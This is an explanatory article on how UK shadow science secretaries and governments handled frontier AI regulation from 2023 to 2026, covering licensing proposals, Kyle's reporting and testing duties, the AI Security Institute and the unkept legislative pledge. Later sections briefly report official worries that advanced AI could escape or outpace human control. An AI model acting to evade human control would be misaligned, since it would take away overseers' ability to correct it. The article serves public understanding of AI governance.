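# UK shadow science and technology secretaries and their positions on frontier AI, 2023–2026

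## The shadow post and the AI policy it faced in 2023

The shadow secretary of state for science, innovation and technology responded to the cabinet minister for science and technology in Parliament on behalf of the UK's official opposition, the largest party outside government. The post existed from 4 September 2023 to 31 August 2026, and four people held it, one from Labour and then three Conservatives. Over the same period, governments of both parties had to decide what to do about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a handful of companies build. The choice was mostly between giving those companies legal duties and relying on their voluntary promises.

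### What a shadow secretary can do

The leader of the opposition picks a shadow cabinet, a team that roughly mirrors the cabinet. Its members speak for the party on their subject, scrutinise the minister they shadow and develop the party's policy, according to *Shadow cabinet*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

Most of the scrutiny happens in the House of Commons, the elected chamber. Each department's ministers answer questions there every few weeks, and the shadow secretary, unlike an ordinary MP, can count on a turn. The shadow secretary also replies first when the minister makes a statement. When the government introduces a bill, the shadow team can propose amendments and force votes on them. These usually fail because the government normally has a majority in the Commons, but they make the minister give reasons on the record and occasionally offer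 a concession to avoid a fight. Opposition amendments pass more often in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, where no party has a majority, though the Commons can remove them.

The shadow post carries no power to make law. A shadow secretary has no department or civil servants and cannot give orders to a regulator or an AI company.

A shadow secretary's pledge can still matter, because the shadow secretary may soon be the minister. The Institute for Government calls the opposition a "government in waiting" and notes that most of Keir Starmer's shadow cabinet kept the same briefs when Labour won in 2024. Peter Kyle, for example, went from shadow science secretary to science secretary on 5 July 2024. A pledge may also reach the party's election manifesto, and by convention the Lords do not block a bill that a winning manifesto promised. Before a general election, senior civil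 servants hold private talks with the opposition about its plans, so officials may begin preparing for a policy while the party is still in opposition.

A party does not have to keep the promise, though, and a new prime minister can give the brief to someone else. When Kyle spoke for Labour, the law required an election by January 2025. When the Conservatives who followed him spoke, the next election could be as late as 2029, so their statements were a much poorer guide to what any government would soon do.

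### The holders

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023. Labour created a matching shadow post seven months later. In the meantime, Lucy Powell, the shadow culture secretary, covered digital policy, which had belonged to the culture department before DSIT existed. She never held the shadow DSIT post but belongs in the list because Labour's early idea of licensing AI developers came from her.

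| Holder | Party | Position | Dates | Science secretary opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy Powell | Labour | Shadow culture secretary, covering digital policy | Until September 2023 | Michelle Donelan; Chloe Smith during Donelan's maternity leave |
| Peter Kyle | Labour | Shadow science secretary | 4 September 2023 to 5 July 2024 | Michelle Donelan |
| Andrew Griffith | Conservative | Shadow science secretary | 8 July to 5 November 2024 | Peter Kyle |
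| Alan Mak | Conservative | Shadow science secretary | 5 November 2024 to 22 July 2025 | Peter Kyle |
| Julia Lopez | Conservative | Shadow science secretary | 22 July 2025 to 31 August 2026 | Peter Kyle; Liz Kendall from 5 September 2025 |

These tenures were short. Griffith served for just under four months in the interim team that Sunak led after losing the election, and Parliament's summer break took up much of that time. Kemi Badenoch then won the Conservative leadership and gave the brief to Mak in her first shadow cabinet. Mak held it for eight and a half months, until Lopez took over in a reshuffle that the BBC covered in *Cleverly returns to Tory front bench as Badenoch reshuffles team*. Lopez held the post longest, at a little over thirteen months.

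### How the department and the post ended

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, broke up DSIT on taking office. The first reports described a merger. In the Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026), the news from Downing Street on 20 July was that DSIT would join the Department for Business and Trade. That is right for science and wrong for AI. The fact sheet that followed two days later, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, divides DSIT's work among three places:

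- Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.
- Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, which got the word "digital" back in its name.
- AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister.

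In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, Heloise Dunlop calls the change a mistake. She accepts that DSIT struggled at first to influence the rest of government, but argues that it could look at AI as a whole, alongside other new technologies and the government's own digital plans, and that it had just got through the upheaval of being set up. The new AI minister's responsibilities are split between two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service.

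On 31 August 2026, six weeks after the government made its change, Badenoch followed by dropping the shadow science and technology post. She made Claire Coutinho shadow secretary for business, innovation, science and trade, opposite Jonathan Reynolds. Coutinho was on maternity leave when appointed, so Lopez is covering the role until the end of 2026, as reported in City AM's *Badenoch bets on experience*.

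This makes it less clear who now speaks for the Conservatives on frontier AI. Lopez is covering the job that shadows the department that took science, but AI strategy went elsewhere. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Louise Haigh as minister for the Cabinet Office and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a title that now usually goes with that department. Alex Burghart shadows her, so the AI Security Institute appears to fall within his brief, though the party has not said so explicitly. The Conservative Party's *Conservatives announce new Shadow Cabinet* (2026), dated 7 September, has a few lines on each member's task, none of which mentions AI. It lists Coutinho only as shadow business and trade secretary and does not mention Lopez.

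### The white paper of March 2023

In 2023, Labour began to work out a position on AI in response to a Conservative policy that was only just taking shape. The government first set out this policy in a white paper in March 2023. It restated and revised the policy in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the public consultation on the white paper.

The white paper proposed no new AI regulator and no AI law. It gave five principles to the regulators Britain already had, such as those for competition, data protection and medicines, and asked each to apply them in its own field:

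- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right

The principles were non-statutory, so regulators had no legal duty to apply them. Many respondents to the consultation saw benefits in creating one. The UK government stayed with the non-statutory approach because it would be easier to adapt, and promised to keep the matter under review. In the meantime, it asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and offered £10 million to build their expertise.

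The government reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on where and how people use it, so rules should apply at the point of use. This is sensible for most AI, and the government never abandoned it. The approach is weakest for a company that builds a general model that thousands of others then use.

The government illustrated the problem with a hypothetical case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The supplier built the tool on a foreign developer's powerful model, which had been trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. The law will commonly hold the accountancy firm liable and, in limited circumstances, the supplier. The developer, whose model introduced the bias, is the hardest of the three to hold liable.

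That example concerns bias, an ordinary harm with an existing body of law. The government also listed the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons design among the risks, and it is even less clear which sector's regulator would be in charge of that.

### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

In an October 2023 speech that addressed the most powerful AI models, Prime Minister Sunak said the UK would not "rush to regulate". The UK government later explained its worry that hasty rules might be the wrong ones and strike a poor balance between risk and innovation. Sunak also said the ultimate goal was an international approach in which countries work together to make sure AI systems are safe before release. The two positions are in tension, because a government with no power to delay a release depends on the developer's goodwill to make sure the model is safe first.

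The government tried to organise that goodwill at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which addressed the risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them. Separately, a number of governments and leading AI companies agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before and after companies deploy them. The companies pledged to give the UK's new testing body priority access to their systems. Before the summit, Donelan, the science secretary, had written to seven frontier companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did.

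The voluntary approach did get results, but a company that published a thin policy or withheld a model from testing would not have broken any law.

The new testing body was the AI Safety Institute (AISI). *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say's report on its later change of name, gives its original purpose as evaluating the risks of frontier AI. The UK government gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and sharing information with other governments, companies and researchers. The number of people working on AI at DSIT rose from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, counting AISI and the policy directorate together.

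AISI had no legal powers over developers, so it could not demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. The government said AISI was "not a regulator" and would not certify any model as safe, because the government doubted that existing techniques were good enough to do so. If AISI found a potentially dangerous capability, it would, "where appropriate", talk to the developer about safeguards and work with the government's existing risk and regulatory bodies. No Act of Parliament established AISI or set out its powers. Ministers had created it by their own decision, and later ministers could change it the same way.

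### When binding rules would become necessary

Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* (2024), a news report from 6 February 2024, described that day's consultation response as the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough in some circumstances.

In its response, the UK government went further than that in one respect, writing that AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country" once understanding of the risks has matured. It gave several reasons for thinking that its own sector-by-sector system would miss some problems. A flaw in one general-purpose model can cause harm across many sectors at once, and no single regulator's remit covers such a model. Businesses that use it may be badly placed to find its faults. Developers compete intensely, and their commercial incentives may not always match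 the public good. If many more firms learned to build such systems, voluntary arrangements would become much harder to run.

What the government would not do was say that the time had come. It set out conditions instead, and since later arguments turn on them they are worth giving in full. It would consider binding measures if it determined that:

1. existing mitigations were no longer adequate; and
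2. it had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.

It would consider legislation only if, in addition:

3. it was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively; and
4. it judged that existing legal powers could not effectively mitigate the risks.

And before actually legislating:

5. it would need to be confident that it could impose the measures in a way that significantly reduced risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

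The test is demanding because all its conditions must be met, and meeting the first four only gets ministers as far as considering a law. Ministers judge whether each condition is met, and the test contains no date or measurable trigger, such as a given result in AISI's evaluations. The condition about voluntary measures is the easiest to meet as written, because it refers to *all* relevant parties, so one important developer's refusal to cooperate might be enough. The last condition is the hardest, because any rule places some burden on developers, and a minister who did not want to legislate could always judge that burden undue.

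The government gave more detail about what the rules might look like. They would apply only to the few companies developing "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term in this document for roughly what it had called frontier AI at Bletchley. It suggested identifying these models by combining the amount of computing power used in training with tests of dangerous capabilities, and adjusting the thresholds as the technology changed. The companies' duties might cover transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and action against misuse or unfair bias. The government left open who would enforce the rules, whether some capabilities should trigger limits on releasing a model openly, and when it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

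By February 2024, the Conservative government had accepted in principle that the few companies at the frontier of AI should face binding rules, a position Labour would campaign on. The parties still disagreed about when to introduce the rules and how much evidence to wait for. Lopez, who would later shadow the department, was by then its minister for data and digital infrastructure. The Conservatives lost office five months later without introducing a bill.

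## Labour in opposition: from licences to binding rules, 2023–2024

Labour's first proposal was stricter than the one it took into the 2024 election. In early June 2023 Lucy Powell, then shadow culture secretary, told the Guardian that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI models. By the following summer, Peter Kyle was promising to make law roughly what the companies had already agreed to do voluntarily.

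### Powell's licence

Powell was worried about large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because other companies build them into all kinds of tools. In the interview, which Fox News reported, she complained that no regulation covered how developers built, managed or controlled these models. She wanted developers to hold a licence "in order to build these models", and pointed to medicines and nuclear power as good examples. According to The Spectator's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023), she suggested that an arm's-length body, which ministers do not run from day to day, could operate the scheme.

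Her two examples require approval at different stages. A drug company needs approval to run clinical trials and again before it sells the medicine, so the regulator has evidence about the product itself when it makes the second decision. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it installs a reactor. Powell's wording is closer to the nuclear case, which would have put the decision before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so the licensing body would mostly have been judging the company and its plans.

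Powell does not seem to have addressed this. As far as the press reports show, she also did not say which models were advanced enough to need a licence, what an applicant would have to prove, or what would happen to a company that trained a model without one. When Sarah Montague asked her on BBC radio's *The World at One* how the system would work, she replied, "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework", and said she would quickly bring together a group to draw up some guard rails.

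The Spectator saw the interview as part of a Labour habit of promising to do better than the government without explaining how. It also made fun of Powell for admitting that she had asked chatbots for jokes about the Conservative Party. The criticism about missing detail was fair. But Montague had also asked whether the government was already doing what Powell wanted, and it wasn't. Powell wanted developers to be licensed, while the only law the government expected to introduce was a duty on existing regulators to have regard to the principles in its white paper.

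The harms Powell named were bias, discrimination and surveillance. Catastrophic risk was in the news the same day because Matt Clifford, an adviser to Rishi Sunak, had warned that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years, but Powell's case for a licence did not depend on that risk.

Keir Starmer backed the general direction a week later at London Tech Week, an annual industry conference. Morrison (2023) reported in *Keir Starmer wants to "speed up" pace of AI regulation* that Starmer wanted "an overarching regulatory framework of some sort" and said that foundation models (large general-purpose models) needed regulation. Morrison added that this could include licences, though Starmer's quoted remarks did not mention them.

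Powell's next major AI speech, in July, was mostly about workers. The New Statesman's *Labour says government approach to AI leaves workers disadvantaged* (2023) reports that she attacked biased algorithms, "robot firing" and a "confused, chaotic and slow" government, but does not mention licences. Labour never announced that it had dropped licensing. As late as November 2023, an industry source told the New Statesman (2023) that Labour frontbenchers had discussed it, and warned that it would need tiers to avoid disadvantaging smaller businesses.

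### Kyle's three duties

Kyle set out his own policy on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. A Labour government would "urgently" bring in binding regulation for the small group of companies building the most powerful models. Lloyd (2023), in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*, gives two of the duties, and Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* adds the third:

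- to report before training a model above a certain capability threshold
- to carry out safety tests under independent oversight
- to maintain strong information security

Kyle cited more serious risks than Powell had, saying that such models, left unchecked, could spread misinformation, undermine elections and "help terrorists build weapons". He called Sunak "inaction man" because the prime minister had told the public that AI carried grave national security risks and had then said he would not rush to act.

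A week later, Matt Rodda, another Labour frontbencher, made a strong, short argument for a law when he stood in for Kyle as Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, reported to the Commons on the summit. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Rodda asked how the government would compel a new company with advanced capabilities to join a voluntary scheme, and what would happen if an existing member stopped cooperating. He pointed out that the government's legislative programme included a bill on London pedicabs but none on frontier AI. Donelan talked about existing regulators and the need for speed, but did not answer either question about the scheme.

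Both parties supported AISI, but Labour complained that its remit was too narrow. On 15 November, in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), Kyle asked why AISI was not also looking for new uses of AI in public services, as Rodda had asked six days before. Saqib Bhatti, a junior science minister, answered that AISI would look at the risks. His answer was reasonable, because a body that both promotes a technology and tests it for danger has a conflict of interest. In their questions that month, neither Kyle nor Rodda asked for AISI to have any power over developers.

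### From a voluntary code to a statutory one

Kyle added a duty of disclosure in a BBC television interview with Laura Kuenssberg on 4 February 2024. Under the Bletchley agreement, companies had volunteered to cooperate with governments on testing. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* quotes Kyle as saying that Labour would replace this "voluntary code" with a "statutory code". Developers would have to release all their test data and "tell us what they are testing for". The second requirement matters because a company that never tests for a dangerous ability will have no bad results to disclose. Kyle said the process would help AISI reassure the public that the most advanced work was under independent scrutiny.

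"Release" could mean publishing the data or giving it to officials. Silicon UK and Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* both took Kyle to mean sharing it with the government. His wording later changed to "safety reports" in accounts of his March speech and "safety data" in June. AISI could use raw results to check a developer's conclusions itself, whereas a report might contain only the developer's own account. Kyle does not seem to have said whether he meant raw results or reports.

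Kyle justified the code mainly by comparing AI with social media, where he said lawmakers and regulators had been "behind the curve". The mother of the murdered teenager Brianna Ghey had just called for tighter controls on social media for under-16s, and Computing linked his remarks to the danger that chatbots and deepfakes pose to young people.

The comparison works well as an argument about timing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, had made the same point in November, telling the New Statesman that a technology is much harder to regulate once the economy depends on it. The Online Safety Act had taken six years to go from idea to law, and social media had changed a great deal by then. That delay is a reason to start early, but also a warning that a law can be out of date by the time it passes.

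It works less well as an argument for this particular code. Many of the harms that social media does to children come from how the platforms operate, and people can make deepfakes with models far from the frontier. The government would have learned little about either problem from a handful of companies' test data. It would have learned more about the weapons risk that Kyle had raised in November.

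Kyle gave the interview during a week-long trip to the United States. In Washington he met officials from the National Security Council and the Department of Commerce, according to *Rishi bides his time on AI* (Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke, 2024). His schedule also included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which his code would probably have bound.

He made the argument in the Commons on 21 February, two weeks after the government published its response to the white paper consultation. He told Donelan that her own white paper accepted that every jurisdiction would need mandatory reporting of frontier AI, and that the US and the EU had "already done it". He said she seemed to be waiting for a Labour government to keep the country safe (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). Donelan answered that she would not "take any lectures from the Opposition" and that Britain had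 the first institute in the world doing pre-deployment testing.

Kyle overstated his case. In its response, the government had said that every country would eventually need to legislate once it understood the risks better, which was a vaguer and later commitment than mandatory reporting. He was right about the United States, where President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports from developers. The EU had agreed on its AI Act but had not yet formally adopted it. Donelan's answer did not address Kyle's point, because AISI could test only the models that companies chose to share.

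### What a company would have had to do

Under Kyle's proposed rules, a company about to train a model would first have had to work out whether the model would cross a threshold that Labour described in terms of capability. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so in practice the law would have needed a proxy. Biden's order used computing power and generally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in training. Kyle did not say what he would measure or give a figure. A company above the threshold would have had to tell the government but, as far as the pledge shows, could then have gone ahead without waiting for an answer.

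The security duty would have applied during training and for as long as the company held the model. Its most obvious purpose is to prevent theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The duty does not appear in the reports of Kyle's speeches after November 2023.

The safety tests would have come next. "Independent oversight" could mean that AISI ran the tests itself, that it checked tests the company had run, or that the company hired an outside auditor. Kyle did not choose between these options, which differ a good deal in cost and in how far anyone could trust the result. Under the February proposal, the company would then have handed over its data.

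If the tests showed that the model gave real help to someone building a weapon, the company would have had to disclose this, but Kyle never said that the government could then delay or block the release. He named no penalty for failing to report. He also did not explain how a British duty would apply to an American company training a model in America, where most of the companies in question were.

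| | Powell's licence, June 2023 | Kyle's proposals, November 2023 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Obtain permission | Notify the government |
| After training | Not specified | Test under independent oversight and disclose the results |
| Responsible body | An arm's-length body | AISI would use the results; no enforcer named |
| Threshold | "Advanced" models, undefined | A level of capability, not given |
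| Penalty | Not given | Not given |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, by refusing the licence | None stated |

When officials are slow or unsure, a company that needs a licence has to wait for them, whereas a company under a reporting rule can carry on while telling them what it is doing. A licence therefore gives much stronger protection against a dangerous model, but it also puts a much greater burden on a company whose model is harmless.

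A licensing body also needs a standard for refusing a licence. If the government was right to doubt that existing tests could show a model to be safe, a licensing body would often have been guessing. Reporting and testing could have built the knowledge that a later licence would need, which makes Kyle's package a reasonable first step. Its weakness is that the government might have learned of a serious danger and had no legal power to act on it. Kyle does not appear to have made this case for his package, or to have explained in public why he preferred reporting to licences.

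### The Conservative reply

Conservative ministers left open the possibility of a law. At Bletchley, Sunak acknowledged that binding rules would probably be needed one day, but said that this was the time to move quickly without them. Donelan made the fullest case for waiting on 13 December 2023, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She told the MPs that a law takes about a year to pass in Britain, while the next set of models would arrive within six months. She also said that the government needed to understand the risks better before it legislated, and that a hasty law could stifle innovation, as some EU member states feared the EU's law would. She confirmed that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament.

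The point about speed is a good reason to have made the testing agreement first, but not to have put off starting a bill. A law begun in late 2023 would have missed the next models but could have covered the ones after them. Her second argument is harder to answer, because nobody had a well-tested way of deciding which models were dangerous. Donelan had already warned the Commons against "snapshot in time" legislation that would fall behind the technology. A bill could deal with this by letting ministers update the threshold, though Kyle did not say that his would.

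Andrew Griffith, the science minister who would later shadow the department, said more bluntly in February 2024 that Labour "do not have a plan" for balancing AI safety with business growth. This was unfair to the November package, which was more specific than anything the government was prepared to enact, but the package did have gaps. The New Statesman had noted that Labour had not decided whether to create a new regulator or give the job to an existing one.

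### The offer to the technology industry

Throughout this period Kyle also told technology companies that Labour would make things easier for them. He may have begun before he announced the binding rules. *Notes on new UK AISI minister*, a forum post that summarises his Wikipedia page, says he promised in October 2023 to reduce regulation on companies developing and using AI. This third-hand account is weak evidence for his exact words, but his later speeches have much the same tone.

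At a conference held by the trade body techUK in March 2024, Peter Kyle promised a Regulatory Innovation Office, an idea Labour had floated the previous autumn. It would set regulators target times for their decisions and compare their performance with that of other countries. UKTN's *Labour to publish AI strategy and revamp tech regulation, says Peter Kyle* reported that he wanted to support "the next 10 DeepMinds", a reference to the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He said that if digital technology could add 0.5% to productivity growth, "by hook or by crook I will deliver it".

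He also said that Labour was working on an AI strategy, which UKTN understood could appear in the coming weeks. ITPro's *Labour teases AI strategy plans ahead of 2024 general election* (2024) later reported that it was due within a couple of weeks. Labour appears not to have published it before the election.

Kyle linked safety rules to growth through public trust. He argued that people who are pessimistic about AI will be slower to use it, and that Britain would then fall behind countries that adopted it faster. In Computer Weekly's *Labour will use AI to grow the economy by 0.5%*, the requirement for frontier developers to produce safety reports therefore comes alongside a promise that the government would be open about its own algorithms. The argument is plausible, but it works best for rules the public knows about, and few people would hear about a notice filed before a training run.

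Strict rules for a few developers can coexist with quicker decisions for everyone else. The difficulty is with companies that Labour wanted both to encourage and to regulate. Kyle wanted ten more successes like Google DeepMind, which was also one of the few developers his rules would almost certainly cover. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at Fladgate, told Computing that Labour's plans seemed laudable at first but needed a lot more work to make sure they did not discourage investment.

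Some of the people who helped Labour with its AI policy were not party staff. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, passed on a report that Kirsty Innes of the think tank Labour Together was "effectively writing the party's AI policy". It added that Faculty, a British AI company, had lent Kyle's office a staff member to work on AI policy.

### AISI and the manifesto

Kyle made his last major statement on frontier AI in opposition on 12 June 2024, three weeks before the election, again at London Tech Week. Davies reports in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* that Labour would keep AISI and "put it on a statutory footing". An Act of Parliament would then set out AISI's existence and functions, so a later minister could not close it or change its purpose simply by deciding to. The Act would give AISI power over companies only if it also let AISI demand models from them or punish refusals,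 and Kyle did not say that it would.

He repeated that the law would require frontier developers to release their safety data, but he now described its purpose modestly. "We don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code," he said. The law would maintain the code's standards and require new entrants to meet them too. This answered both questions Rodda had put to Donelan in November, since companies could neither stay outside the standards nor abandon them. It also suggested that the companies' existing promises would set the level of the rules, so a developer already keeping those promises would have had little new to do.

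Labour published its manifesto the next day. The pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" is half a sentence in the chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*. The other half promises to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Just before that sentence, the chapter promises faster approvals through a Regulatory Innovation Office, and a little earlier it offers support for the AI sector and an end to planning barriers for data centres.

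The pledge leaves out reporting, testing, information security and AISI, so a government could keep it by passing a much weaker law than the one Kyle had described in November, or a stronger one. Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that Labour had not confirmed which companies it meant. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, another law firm's note, used Kyle's speeches to fill in the details and interpreted the plan as putting existing voluntary commitments into law.

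Transformer expected much the same the day after the election. It thought the law would probably formalise the promises developers had made at the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, to write safety policies, stick to them and test for dangerous capabilities. It also thought companies would almost certainly lobby hard to weaken any bill. Civil servants at the science department had already started drafting one, according to a Politico report that Transformer cited.

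## What became of Labour's pledge in government, 2024–2026

Labour took office in July 2024 having promised binding rules for frontier AI developers. Peter Kyle, who had made most of the case for those rules, became the minister able to introduce them. By December 2026 the government had not introduced an AI bill, and none of the duties Kyle described in opposition was law.

### The first King's Speech and the missing consultation

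The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads to Parliament, sets out the government's planned laws. In Labour's first, on 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Press reports had led people to expect a named AI bill, but the speech did not include one, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond pointed out in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, written for the law firm Bird & Bird. The background notes did not explain what the legislation would require.

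The lawyers were not very surprised, since the government was less than two weeks old. But "seek to establish" is a weaker promise than the manifesto's. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, later called it "somewhat more tentative".

That summer Kyle also promised to "shortly launch a consultation" on the proposals. A consultation paper would have been the natural place to fill the gaps he had left in opposition, such as the threshold, the enforcer and the penalties, but the government seems never to have published one. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) that when she asked for a date, she got a general statement about working with regulators. She also quoted Kyle in July 2024 and Lord Vallance, the science minister, in the summer of 2025 using exactly the same sentence about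 the government's commitment to AI legislation.

In the first months, ministers still described a law that resembled the pledge. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 15 January, Feryal Clark (2025) told an MP that the government intended to introduce "new, binding requirements" on the handful of companies at the frontier. The proposals would build on the voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and put AISI on a "permanent footing". In opposition, Kyle had used the word "statutory", which committed Labour to passing an Act.

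### Why Kyle renamed AISI

On 14 February 2025 Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body and better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

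Kyle still appeared to worry about AI escaping human control after the name change. In his letter, he cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves". At Munich he had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He ruled out bias as a subject, though it had been one of Lucy Powell's main reasons for wanting licences in 2023.

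Kyle told Onwurah in a letter that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He could instruct AISI but not developers. He did not mention the AI bill, a statutory footing or any duty on companies to cooperate in the letter.

### The written answers of 2025

In the summer of 2025 MPs asked DSIT two questions, including whether the government would make AI companies test their models before deployment. On 8 July Clark replied, in a second answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" and deliver the manifesto commitment. She did not say whether the legislation would require testing.

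The other asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. In her reply dated 18 July, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Clark said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. She did not mention AISI's powers or a bill. Two sentences in this reply also appear in the one Olney received when she asked about the consultation, so officials were apparently using one paragraph to answer different questions.

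Policy may not have changed in those ten days, but the government kept to the second reply. Liz Kendall became science secretary on 5 September 2025, when Kyle moved to the business department. On 28 October Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a peer who had asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. She described the institute's research and then repeated the line about the point of use.

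Kendall seems to have said little in public about frontier legislation. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* described the policy she inherited as having "still no AI bill in sight". The day after Lloyd's answer, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". That scope makes some sense for a duty to report training runs in advance, but it would have left every model already in use outside the law.

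There was no King's Speech in 2025. The next came on 13 May 2026, and the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) contains no AI bill and no mention of AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found AI only as a minor part of other proposals. For example, a Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test new products, including AI, in real settings under controlled conditions. A government can introduce bills it has not announced in the speech, but the omission meant the frontier pledge was no longer part of its stated programme.

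### A new prime minister and three demands for a law

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, dismissed Kyle and broke up DSIT. He brought Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister under Kendall, into Cabinet as AI minister. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) presented his Cabinet seat as evidence that the government took the risks of AI seriously and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

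By then MPs and peers had made three separate demands for legislation in one week of September. On the 8th Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass people and escape their control. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on the 11th in support. The signatories, who included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

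Sobel's ban would go further than anything Labour had proposed, including Powell's licence. Like the licence, it would depend on judging a system before anyone had trained it.

On the 14th, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, made a demand with a different motive. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called for a broad AI law because of harms people already suffer, such as sexual deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and unfair discipline at work. Sobel, who chairs this committee too, asked for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government had two months to respond and took until 20 November. In its reply, it stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI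 regulation* (2026).

### AISI's warning and Burnham's plan

In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

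Burnham read out parts of the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, has him offering four principles "to start this conversation":

- people can control AI at every level and step in when it goes wrong
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
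- independent experts check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Business Quarter reports that when MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. The government has given no timetable for a bill.

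The second and third principles overlap a good deal with what Kyle promised in 2023 and 2024, but Kyle had proposed to put his version into British law without waiting for other countries.

### The pledge, item by item

| What Kyle proposed | Legal status, December 2026 | What exists instead |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs in advance | No duty | A request that developers be open about risks |
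| Test models under independent oversight | No duty | AISI tests the models that companies agree to share |
| Give test results to the government | No duty | Companies decide what to share |
| Maintain strong information security | No duty specific to frontier developers | General data protection law, which covers personal data |
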